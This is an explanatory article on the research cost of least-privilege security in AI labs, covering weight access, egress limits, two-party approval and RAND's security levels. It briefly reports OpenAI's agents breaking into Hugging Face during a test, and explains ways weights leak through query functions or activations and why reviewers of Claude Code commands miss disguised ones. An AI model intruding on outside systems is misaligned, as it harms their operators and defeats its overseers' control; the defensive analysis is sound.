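# What least-privilege controls cost machine learning research

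## How access controls slow research, and how to count the cost

Least privilege is a computer security rule that gives a person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. In a machine learning lab, it limits who can read a trained model, change the systems that train it, move data out, or see what a neighbouring team is doing. These limits make theft harder and accidents less likely, but they also add steps to researchers' work, and a lab can count some of the time those steps take.

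### What a lab has to protect

A machine learning model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. The weights determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

Training happens on a cluster, which is thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, wired together to work on one job. A large run can take weeks and hardware fails, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, usually with the extra data needed to restart the run. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. Experiment logs record each run's settings, error messages and scores. They are tiny compared with the weights, but a reader can learn from them what the lab tried and what worked.

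Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats weights and technical ideas as separate assets in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A control that protects one may not protect the other, because weights are a very large file that has to cross a network, while an important idea may fit into a short conversation.

### One researcher's day

A researcher at such a lab can meet several permission checks when she launches a training run. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes OpenAI's checks as of June that year. A login service verifies her identity and can demand more proof if the login looks unusual. The cluster then checks whether her role permits the job she has submitted, and limits what the job may do on the machine and which networks it may reach. If she first has to change the shared infrastructure code, somebody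 else must approve the change.

Later in the morning, the researcher finds that a job from the night before has failed. She can open her own job's logs immediately, but the fault may be in a storage service that another team runs. In that case, she may not have permission to read the logs she needs, and she has to stop partway through the diagnosis.

A researcher who wants to open a checkpoint to find out why a model has become worse at arithmetic needs to read the storage that holds weights. At OpenAI in 2024, this required approval from more than one person, and the access expired after a set period unless she renewed it.

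At the end of her workday, she tries to copy her results to an outside service for plotting. The cluster allows outbound connections only to destinations on an approved list, and the plotting service is not on it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that researchers need enough access to be productive, and that exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate, are sometimes vital.

### The controls

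Standing access is permission that a person holds all the time. Just-in-time access replaces it with permission that a person requests, receives for a limited period and then loses automatically. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on Google's practice, describes a scheduled form, in which an engineer holds the access for an on-call shift, and an on-demand form, in which the engineer asks each time. The chapter advises against protecting everything equally. In its example company, all staff may read public data and nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data.

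Multi-party authorization requires at least one other person to approve a sensitive action. When two people are required, it is called two-party authorization. It makes it harder for a dishonest employee acting alone or an intruder with one stolen account to do harm, and the second person also catches typing mistakes. It depends on the approver being free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who is uncomfortable turning down a manager standing at the desk, and say the system has little value if nobody can say no.

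An egress limit caps or blocks data leaving a protected network. It is well suited to protecting model weights, because a thief would have to move a lot of data to steal them.

Compartmentalization restricts knowledge of a project to named people, which an egress limit cannot do. Some technology companies call it tenting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times in 2025, reports that staff working on OpenAI's o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance for the project.

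Most of these systems also need break-glass access, an emergency route that skips normal approval and leaves a log for later review. Barrett and colleagues suggest that teams go through each week's uses together. If people keep using it for the same task, the normal route probably lacks something they need.

### The kinds of cost

Access friction is the lost time, interruptions and abandoned work caused by having to obtain or use permission. A lab can measure some of these much more easily than others.

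| Cost | What a lab can measure | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the request | Minutes spent on the form | Easy |
| Waiting | Time from request to approval, from the access system's records | Easy, though the records do not show who sat idle |
| Losing the thread | Gap between approval and the next useful action | Moderate, with activity logging |
| Slower incident response | Time from alarm to repair, with and without an approval step | Moderate: incidents are few and differ widely |
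| Experiments never tried | Number of runs before and after a new control; surveys | Hard |
| Ideas not shared | Surveys; help that crosses team boundaries | Hard |
| Staff who leave | Exit interviews, refused job offers | Hard: people leave for several reasons at once |

An access system records every request, but not the cases where a researcher expects approval to take a day and runs a less interesting experiment instead. Evidence of this loss is mostly testimony. In the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop on American universities, a speaker named Schrag said that every piece of research-security infrastructure at Columbia University causes some friction, and suggested that it may deter researchers from international collaborations. This is an informed administrator's impression and isn't based on a count.

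Ideas lost to access controls are easier to describe than to count. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers with broad access to source code learn from it and fix bugs outside their own jobs. They add that openness also improves security, because bad code is harder to slip in unnoticed when many people read the code. Restricting access reduces these benefits.

Another speaker at the National Academies workshop cited data suggesting that some foreign students had chosen not to return to the United States, partly because of possible extra vetting. The wider political climate was also part of the explanation, and nobody separated the two effects. Enforcement can also directly reduce a lab's staff. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 over their handling of sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute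 the company's account and say they had been pressing for more cooperation with outsiders on safety.

All of these burdens come from restricting staff. Containing AI models also slows research, and the two are easy to confuse. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and OpenAI then tightened the environments in which it trains and evaluates models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use when they run. Neither figure measures how long a researcher waits for a colleague's approval. Some of the delay may still come from restricting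 staff, since OpenAI's changes included a reduction in standing privileges, and it did not say how much delay that caused.

### Counting the hours

For the costs that leave a record, a simple formula will do:

*hours lost per request = filing time + (share of the wait spent idle × waiting time) + time to resume work*

The middle term has two factors because people can often do other work while they wait. Someone who answers email or starts a different job during a two-hour wait loses much less than two hours.

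Suppose a hypothetical lab has 200 researchers who each make 3 access requests a week. Each request takes 5 minutes to file and 2 hours to be answered. The researcher is idle for a quarter of the wait and then needs 10 minutes to get back into the work, so each request loses 5 + 30 + 10 = 45 minutes. Across 600 requests a week, the lab loses 450 hours, or about 5.6% of the 8,000 hours its researchers work. With a 40-hour week, that percentage depends only on requests per person and minutes lost per request, so it is the same for a lab of any size.

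If software approved the same requests against a written policy, and each took 3 minutes in total with no waiting or lost train of thought, the weekly loss would drop to 30 hours, about 0.4%. The 420 hours saved equal the working week of ten or eleven people. The table adds two more invented cases, in which only the idle share changes.

| Invented case | Minutes per request | Hours per week | Share of working time |
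|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hour wait, none of it idle | 15 | 150 | 1.9% |
| 2-hour wait, a quarter idle | 45 | 450 | 5.6% |
| 2-hour wait, all of it idle | 135 | 1,350 | 16.9% |
| Automatic approval | 3 | 30 | 0.4% |

The estimated cost varies by a factor of nine depending on the idle share, the one input an access system cannot supply. A lab therefore cannot estimate the cost from its average approval time alone.

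Measuring idleness requires observing what people do. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) used software to log 2,267 hours of computer activity by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. The software recorded which windows people used, and the researchers counted an interrupted task as resumed once someone had spent more than 15 seconds back in it. A lab could log its own access requests in the same way if its staff accepted the surveillance.

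The evidence on the time to resume is better. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers and measured the gap between returning to the code and making the first edit. The gap was under a minute in only 10% of sessions and over 30 minutes in about 30%. They did not know why each break had happened and suspected that many of the longest gaps were debugging, so the figures probably overstate the delay caused by interruption alone. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* gives 10 to 15 minutes as the usual delay, but apparently from much the same recordings, so it is hardly independent support. The 10 minutes in the example is at the low end of that range.

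Resumption time also varies, although the formula treats it as constant. According to *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017), the longer a task is paused, the longer it takes to rebuild the state of the problem. Iqbal and Horvitz cite earlier work in which people took longer to recover from interruptions during heavy mental work. Both effects apply to the researcher with the failed job, who is stopped mid-diagnosis and may wait for hours. Shortening the wait should therefore save more than the formula predicts.

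The formula also omits the approver's time. If a colleague spends 2 minutes reading each of the 600 requests and 10 minutes getting back to work, the invented lab loses another 120 hours, or 1.5%. Also missing are the time of the engineers who build and run the access system, the chips that stand idle while a job waits, and refused requests. An average wait also hides bad cases. Nine approvals that take 5 minutes each and one that takes a little over 19 hours average 2 hours, and the slow one may have held up a training run. Anyone who uses a workaround, such as a shared password, drops out of the records, so the measured loss can fall when people start to evade the control.

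Automatic approval has its own drawback, because no second person reviews the request. The software can check that the requester belongs to the right team and that the request matches a real task, but it cannot detect that a colleague has no good reason to be asking that week.

### Protection against speed

The argument for accepting slower research is that access controls guard against theft and error. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Barrett and colleagues ask engineers to consider how many of the commands they type by hand could cause an outage with a single mistake. The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND, an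 American research institute, grades the defence of model weights from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the most capable states.

The case against strict access controls is that they slow a lab down, and a slower lab falls behind its rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was describing the pressure on them and didn't estimate how much security slows research. Some who favour speed go further and argue that a fast enough lab stays ahead even if its secrets leak.

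Aschenbrenner accepts that a 10% slowdown might hurt a single lab. He calls the situation a tragedy of the commons because each lab bears its own delay, while the whole country benefits from keeping its lead. He argues that keeping 90% of the pace as a national advantage is better than losing all of it to theft. The 10% is his illustration, not a measurement, and his argument depends on theft being close to certain without controls.

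The case for controls still holds under weaker assumptions, up to a point. If theft wipes out the whole advantage and the controls always prevent it, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile once the chance of theft without them exceeds 10%. If the controls only halve that chance, the threshold rises to about 18%. It rises again if a theft would erase only part of the lead, as advocates of speed believe. Aschenbrenner replies that a lead cut from a year or two to a month or two would leave no time for work on safety. He also expects governments to impose strict security eventually, and thinks that labs that start early will lose less time than labs that have to do it all at once.

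Anthropic took a milder position in *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), writing that "security can sometimes interfere with productivity" but that there are creative ways to limit the effects. It recommended that nobody hold persistent access to production-critical systems, and that staff instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The statement about productivity was a forecast, because the company was still putting two-party control in place, and it gave no figures for the time its researchers lost.

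## How many people need direct access to model weights

The burden a control on model weights places on research depends on how many people it affects. Anthropic's 2023 advice that staff ask a coworker for time-limited access is a small burden in a lab where ten people need the weights and a large one where five hundred do. Public figures on how many people need access are scarce, and they are hard to compare because "access" covers several different permissions.

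### Five degrees of access

The weakest form of access to a model's weights is permission to send prompts, which every chatbot customer has. The user types text and the model answers, while the weights stay on the lab's servers.

A researcher can also fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Fine-tuning is extra training on a model that has already been trained. The researcher supplies examples and settings, a program loads the weights and adjusts them, and the researcher gets back scores and a changed model to query.

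Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. Researchers record them while the model runs to find out how it reached the answer.

Loading a checkpoint on a machine one controls is a much broader permission. The person can run any code on the machine that holds the weights, so she can read the entire file even if she only meant to check part of it. Copying the file is the strongest form of access, because the copy may end up somewhere the lab can't monitor.

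An engineer with limited access to a model can sometimes get all of its weights by using that access repeatedly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which an engineer can call until they have the whole model. A tool that lets engineers run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) has the same flaw, because an engineer can write one whose value reveals weights.

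Activations can also leak weights. Many layers of a model multiply a list of *n* numbers by a matrix of weights, *W*. If *X* is a matrix of *n* independent inputs side by side and *Y* is the matrix of matching outputs, then *Y = WX*. Anyone who has both *X* and *Y* can recover every weight in the layer by computing *W = YX⁻¹*. But *Y* holds exactly as many numbers as *W*, so a thief would have to carry out about as much data as if she had copied the layer directly. A limit on the volume of output can therefore prevent this kind of theft even when nobody can tell what the output means.

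Prompt access leaks less, but it still leaks some information. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, said that academic and industry researchers, including some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had recovered one layer of OpenAI's models through the public interface. Nevo knew of no case in which anyone had taken a whole frontier model this way, and the experts he had consulted ranged from calling that trivial to calling it mathematically impossible.

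### What each job requires

The table matches the main jobs in a lab to these permissions, based on an interpretation of what the work involves rather than on any lab's records.

| Job | What usually suffices | When people ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first, largest training run) | Starting jobs, reading logs and scores | A run goes wrong and someone wants to open a checkpoint |
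| Inference engineering (making the model run fast and cheaply) | Speed tests on random weights | An error appears only with the real weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning jobs, sample answers | Someone changes the training method itself |
| Interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) | Reading and editing activations | A method analyses the weights directly |
| Evaluation | Prompts, sometimes fine-tuning | Rarely |
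| On-call operations | Restarting jobs, reading system logs | Checkpoints have to move to new storage |

Most people who work on pretraining don't need direct access to the weights, though the training program does. A lab can therefore let people run training without letting them read the resulting weights. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of measures for AI developers, recommends that only authorised users be able to start or change a training run. This restriction protects the model from tampering without requiring those users to have the weights.

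An inference engineer spends much of her time on kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chips. A kernel's speed depends mainly on the shape of the matrices, so she can run most tests with random numbers instead of real weights. She does need the real weights to test quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, because the only way to learn how much quality the model loses is to run the real model.

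Evaluators mostly need to query a model, though some also need to see more of its output than customers do. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Evaluators need a wider interface to read that text, but they don't need to hold the weights.

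On-call engineers are a difficult case because keeping a cluster running involves moving checkpoints between storage systems, which means copying them. A program can do the copying, but someone has to be able to start it and repair it when it fails.

Nevo conceded that, in a sense, hundreds of staff have a real need for weight access, including model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers. RAND also holds that most uses do not require people to have unrestricted read access to the full weights. Hundreds of people may therefore need to use the weights in their work while only a few need direct access to the file.

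### RAND's case for a shorter list

Much of the current argument about how many people need access goes back to the 2024 RAND study. Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were people from national security agencies and the security industry, independent AI specialists, and experts on insider threats.

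The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. They showed the interviewees draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could debate. They then placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks, and adjusted the result in further rounds of consultation. The result is organised expert judgment, and RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not as averages. RAND did not measure how much research time any of the defences took up.

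SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should also stop most professionals who go after easy targets. SL3 extends this to organised cybercriminals and the lab's own disgruntled employees. SL4 should hold against the standard operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 against the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

The number of people with access becomes important at SL3. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access, and the controls aren't meant to protect against insiders, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Nobody has standing access. A member of the security staff reviews each sensitive action beforehand, which RAND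 says may cause a significant delay.

In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo advised labs to first gather every copy of the weights into one system that controls and records access, so that no copies remain on laptops. The next step is to cut the number of people who can read the weights in full, and the last is to harden the interfaces so that people who lost full access can still do their jobs.

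He supported the cut in numbers with a calculation. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. The table extends his calculation to other headcounts and adds a case in which each person is 99.9% reliable.

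| People who can read the weights | Chance of a leak if each is 98% reliable | Chance of a leak if each is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 26% |

Nevo called the estimate somewhat simplistic, and its weak point is the 2%. He gave no period over which it applies, and it reflects how well a manager can know an employee, not how often employees steal. Taken literally, it makes a leak almost certain at any lab where hundreds of people can read the weights. Either such thefts have happened unnoticed, or 2% is too high for the few years in which these models have existed. The calculation still shows why the number of people with access matters. To keep the total risk below 10%, a lab needs each person's chance of leaking the weights to be below about 1 in 2,800 if 300 people have access, but only below 1 in 475 if 50 do.

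The experts disagreed about how far to cut the list of people with access. Some told RAND that a lab cannot secure its weights unless it reduces the list aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. At SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the damage varied widely. Nevo called the choice "a very painful tradeoff". These are informed opinions from people who knew the labs, but they do not include a count of lost hours.

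### The counts that exist

Only one public number describes how many people actually had access. Nevo said in August 2024 that hundreds of people could reach the weights even in the labs he thought took security most seriously. He named no lab, gave no exact count and did not separate people who could read the file from people who could use it. RAND's 100, 50 and 20 are recommended limits, and some of its interviewees wanted a limit in the low tens.

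Nevo's figure is more than two years old, so it can't serve as a current count for any developer. The labs employ many more people than they did in 2024, which raises the number with access. Some have also tightened their controls. Anthropic has limited data leaving its systems and cut standing access in 2026, and OpenAI reduced standing privileges after its agents broke into Hugging Face. These measures reduce the number of people with standing access, but they may barely change the number who can get access on request. No developer appears to have published either number.

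### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI showed in its June 2024 post how a lab can give many people access without making it permanent for all of them. A service called AccessManager handled researchers' approvals and expiring grants, sending each request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. The policy can be strict for model weights and loose for an ordinary dataset.

AccessManager also addresses a common reason staff hold too much access. Researchers who can't work out which narrow role covers the storage they need tend to ask for a broad one that does. With AccessManager, they search for the resource and GPT-4 suggests roles that would open it. They can reject a bad suggestion, and so can approvers where the policy requires them. According to OpenAI, pointing people to specific roles reduces dependence on broad, over-permissive ones.

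This saves time on finding and filing the right request, but it doesn't shorten the wait for an approver, which was the largest part of the 45-minute request in the invented example. OpenAI did not publish approval times, the number of requests or the number of people who could ask for weights. Expiry also restricts access less than it seems to if approvers renew grants without asking why, because a researcher whose access is always renewed has standing access in practice. The post describes the system in 2024, when OpenAI said it expected its controls to change.

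### Who counts as an insider

The number of people who could obtain weights at Anthropic also affected what the company promised the public. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it commits to as its models become more capable. The May 2025 version included a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), under which Anthropic promised to protect weights against threats including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

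Anthropic's commitment on employees covered basic insiders, whom it defined as people with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. The standard excluded the risk from sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model ...". It also excluded the risk from insiders whom a state had compromised.

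Under these definitions, the company's promise did not cover anyone it allowed to request the weights. Replacing standing access with just-in-time access would make theft harder, since a thief would have to request access first and would leave a record. But it would not have reduced the number of people the standard excluded, because being able to make a request was enough to exclude them.

In late 2025 an outside critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Amazon and Google ran Anthropic's models in their data centres, and Microsoft was about to. He reasoned that if an executive at one of those companies backed a theft, its espionage team could gain access to the machines and extract the weights. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and its exception for insiders could not apply to a cloud company's employees, who are not Anthropic's insiders in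 any ordinary sense. He thought such a theft was unlikely, and mainly objected that Anthropic's written commitment did not match its practice.

A senior security officer at Anthropic said that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Another employee said that the policy didn't cover the scenario. He read "insider" as including people at partner companies who have authorised access, and pointed to a similar definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The critic estimated that this definition would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. The employee replied that most people in the category would be Anthropic's own staff, and that he didn't believe thousands of people at partners had authorised access. These figures were guesses made in an argument, so they aren't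 reliable counts.

The employee then conceded that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not know why the policy included access to systems that process them. His reading narrowed the exception, so the promise would cover a technician who can touch a server but has no permission to read its contents. He suspected, without being confident, that such a person would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, and said he would push for clearer wording.

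Much therefore depends on how useful physical access is to a thief. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that none of its own operators can read a customer's data, and that an outside auditor had found no gaps. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited time at the hardware have a long record of success. Confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that runs nothing but approved code, could settle part of this dispute. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

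### Moving the work behind an interface

A lab that wants to end some people's direct access to model weights without stopping their work has to give them another way to use the weights. RAND proposes three, which differ in how much freedom they give researchers.

One way to limit access to the weights is to give users a set of functions that the security team has checked. The public gets a function that takes text and returns text. For reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the study suggests a pair of functions. The forward function takes the numbers that represent an input and returns the output of the model's last layer. The backward function takes gradients for that layer (numbers that show how each output should change to reduce the error) and returns gradients for the input. Researchers can then design the training signal without seeing the layers in between. Nevo said that a lab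 might offer its staff 50 such functions. He expected many employees to complain about being limited to predefined code, and some had already complained to his team.

Researchers who need to write their own code could send it to a secure server that runs any code but limits how much output it returns. RAND suggests capping total output at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. It also describes a looser arrangement in which each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. The study assumes a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), but advises labs to plan as if a thief needed no more than a tenth of that, because weights can be stored in 4 bits each with little loss of quality and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. The next table shows how long theft would take under the monthly quota.

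| Who takes the weights | All 1,000 gigabytes | A useful 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 researchers together | 20 months | 2 months |

So the number of people still matters under this kind of limit, and the study suggests a hard cap on accounts, for example 50. Under the stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a whole server, stealing 100 gigabytes would take almost 30 years, however many people took part. But that limit would also be painful to work with. If 100 people shared a server around the clock, each could take out 4 kilobytes an hour, a little over a page of text.

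Good tools can make that limit easier to work under. Nevo pointed out that a researcher can send the numbers behind a chart, which take far less data than a picture of it, and draw the chart on her own computer. A chart of 1,000 points at two bytes each is 2 kilobytes, which fits in the hourly share above, while a 100-kilobyte image of the same chart would use up 25 hours' worth. Some of RAND's experts thought that a lab could impose such limits with little harm to legitimate work, while others thought that the limits would do severe harm and still not stop thieves.

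The remaining option is an isolated room, where a researcher can do anything with the weights but can't bring in a phone or take out a file. Nevo would reserve it for the rare work that requires reading a lot of the weights freely, and mentioned some interpretability research as a disputed example. The room costs more than the other interfaces and is harder to extend to many people.

All three options require new software. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability, would fail its SL3 benchmark because they give the user the full weights. Somebody would have to rebuild or replace those tools, and the study does not estimate how long that would take.

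Medical researchers can do serious work on data they never see. OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on the records that family doctors in England keep. An analyst writes code and debugs it on dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The platform then runs the code where the records are stored, and the analyst receives results such as summary tables after staff check that they identify nobody.

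Controlling what leaves the system is in one respect easier for an AI lab than for a health data platform. The platform's staff must read everything that leaves, because a single line about one patient can do harm. A few kilobytes of weights are useless to a thief, so a lab can rely much more on measuring how much data leaves. Dummy data also suits much machine learning work. An engineer can test a training program on a tiny model with random weights, find most of the bugs, and send the corrected program to the cluster.

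The comparison does not hold for interpretability. A medical analyst usually knows her question before she runs the code, and the answer is a small table. An interpretability researcher looks at one set of activations to decide which set to look at next. She can't practise on random weights because they have learned nothing. A small public model is a better stand-in, but it may lack the behaviour she wants to explain. If she records 100 million sets of activations with 4,000 numbers in each, at two bytes a number, she also has 800 gigabytes of data, almost as much as the model in RAND's example. She would have to keep the recordings on the secure server and do all her analysis there.

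Kernel engineers can measure speed with random weights, but some faults, such as a number that grows too large for its format, may appear only with the real weights. An engineer without access to them has to diagnose such a fault from whatever output she is allowed to see, perhaps a short error message. Her code is also a security risk, because a kernel handles the weights directly in the chip's memory. Even if the lab keeps her away from the weights file, someone who understands kernels still has to spend time reviewing every change before it runs.

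## Anthropic's weight protections and its 2026 security drive

In May 2025 Anthropic applied several of these controls at once when it activated the ASL-3 standard with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company has since published a good deal about how the standard protects weights but very little about how much time researchers lose to it.

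### Four controls and the people they slow

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls and describes four at some length: two-party control, endpoint software control, change management and egress limits.

Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The process slows researchers when they open a checkpoint and again if debugging outlasts the permission, and it interrupts the colleague who approves. It doesn't affect people who only send prompts or read scores. Anthropic explained the security benefits, chiefly that one stolen account is less likely to expose the weights, but did not report approval times, the number of requests or the refusal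 rate.

Anthropic has evidence from another part of its work that people stop paying attention to requests that are nearly always harmless. Its staff review many of the commands that Claude Code, its coding assistant, proposes. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious. Most users also let the assistant change code without asking. This review checks a model rather than a colleague, but a second person approving requests for weights faces a similar problem, since nearly every request will be honest. Requests for weights should be rarer, though, which makes careful reading more realistic.

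Anthropic's endpoint software control lets laptops and other staff devices run only programs on an approved list, called a binary allowlist. An employee loses time when she first needs an unapproved program, and little or none afterwards. A researcher who tries a new tool every week will therefore lose more time than someone who has worked in the same editor for years. Anthropic called such lists particularly effective against malicious software but did not discuss how long a new program takes to approve.

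Change management covers the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, engineers must sign each change cryptographically so that others can verify who made it, and designated teams own the critical files. These requirements delay engineers when they are merging finished work.

This is the only one of the four controls for which Anthropic made a claim about speed. The company uses Claude to help review routine changes, mostly in less sensitive files, and to shorten the second look at small updates to code that a reviewer has already approved. It wrote that this gives better security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". It published no measurements from before or after, and "significantly" leaves room for a real loss of speed.

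Anthropic added that it still had to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some people or systems were working outside the rules in May 2025, with or without permission. The company did not say how many. The number affects any estimate of the time lost to controls, because staff who hold an exception to a control lose no time to it. If a lab later withdraws its exceptions, its staff will lose more time even without any new controls.

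Anthropic published one figure for a running cost. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, at the low end of the 5–10% that its policy expected the standard to require. The figure covers all security work, not only access controls, and excludes the time other employees spend waiting for access.

### Why a limit on outgoing data can be cheap

Anthropic described its egress limits as more experimental than the other controls. They restrict how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold the weights. A researcher inside one of these environments can load, change and run a model and record what it does without the limits affecting her. They apply only when she sends data out, and she usually sends little.

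The protection comes from a simple relation:

*time = file size / permitted rate*

One terabyte takes about 2.8 hours to transfer out at 100 megabytes a second, and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. Anthropic has not published its limits, so these rates are only illustrations, as are the sizes in the table. Its weights would take longer at the same rates, since it described them in February 2026 as multi-terabyte files.

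| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's logs and scores | 10 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A program packaged with its libraries | 5 gigabytes | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
| A training dataset | 500 gigabytes | 83 minutes | 5.8 days |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| A checkpoint with the data needed to restart training | 3 terabytes | 8.3 hours | 35 days |

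Cutting the rate by a factor of 100 adds more than 11 days to stealing the weights but only about 10 seconds to exporting a day's results. Even if 500 researchers shared the slower connection, each could send out about 170 megabytes a day, or tens of thousands of pages of text. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour is 9,000 times stricter than 1 megabyte a second. A lab that says it has an egress limit could therefore mean one that its researchers barely notice or one that constrains their work throughout the day.

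The permitted transfer rate has to be lower than the size of the weights divided by the time the security team needs to detect and stop a theft. If that takes three days, a limit just under 3.9 megabytes a second protects a 1-terabyte file. RAND advised labs to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the weights, which lowers the limit to just under 0.39 megabytes a second. A lab that halves its detection time can double the permitted rate, so spending on monitoring can reduce how much the limit slows researchers. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025, when it called its limits preliminary and said it expected to reach rates low enough that stealing weights without detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker already deep in its systems.

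Some legitimate work needs large transfers. Anthropic sells access to its models both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so releasing a model means copying its weights between data centres. At 1 megabyte a second, sending one terabyte to three clouds in turn would take five weeks. Staff also have to move checkpoints when a training run changes clusters, and datasets or recordings of a model's activations when a project moves. A small group of infrastructure engineers does most of this work. They need a faster route with its own approvals, and attackers who can't use the slow route will try to find it.

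Unlike research clusters, the clusters that answer customers send out a constant stream of data that could hide a theft of weights, so they are harder to restrict. Suppose a service produces a trillion tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) every day, at about 4 bytes each. Its ordinary answers would total about 46 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte of weights could be copied out in six hours.

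An egress limit does little to protect research secrets, because they take up almost no space. It also doesn't stop anyone from tampering with a model, misusing it inside the cluster, or stealing a disk. By itself, it doesn't stop a patient thief either. Someone sending data at a tenth of a 1-megabyte-per-second limit could move a terabyte in about 116 days, and only monitoring where the data goes would catch them.

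Anthropic reported that setting limits on outbound data also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff first had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems. A lab does most of that work only once and can keep using what it learns.

### Ten controls in 2026

In its February 2026 report Anthropic listed ten notable controls on model weights. Egress limits, two-party control and the allowlist were all among them. The other seven differ greatly in what they ask of staff:

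- Anthropic requires hardware security keys for logging in, and lets only approved devices that it manages reach systems containing weights. An employee loses a few seconds per login and can't use her own computer.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Cloud rules block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and reject sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations. An employee notices these rules when she is travelling or makes a mistake.
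- Anthropic separates its networks by sensitivity and collects security logs centrally. The separation can get in the way of a project that spans two networks, while logging asks nothing of staff directly.

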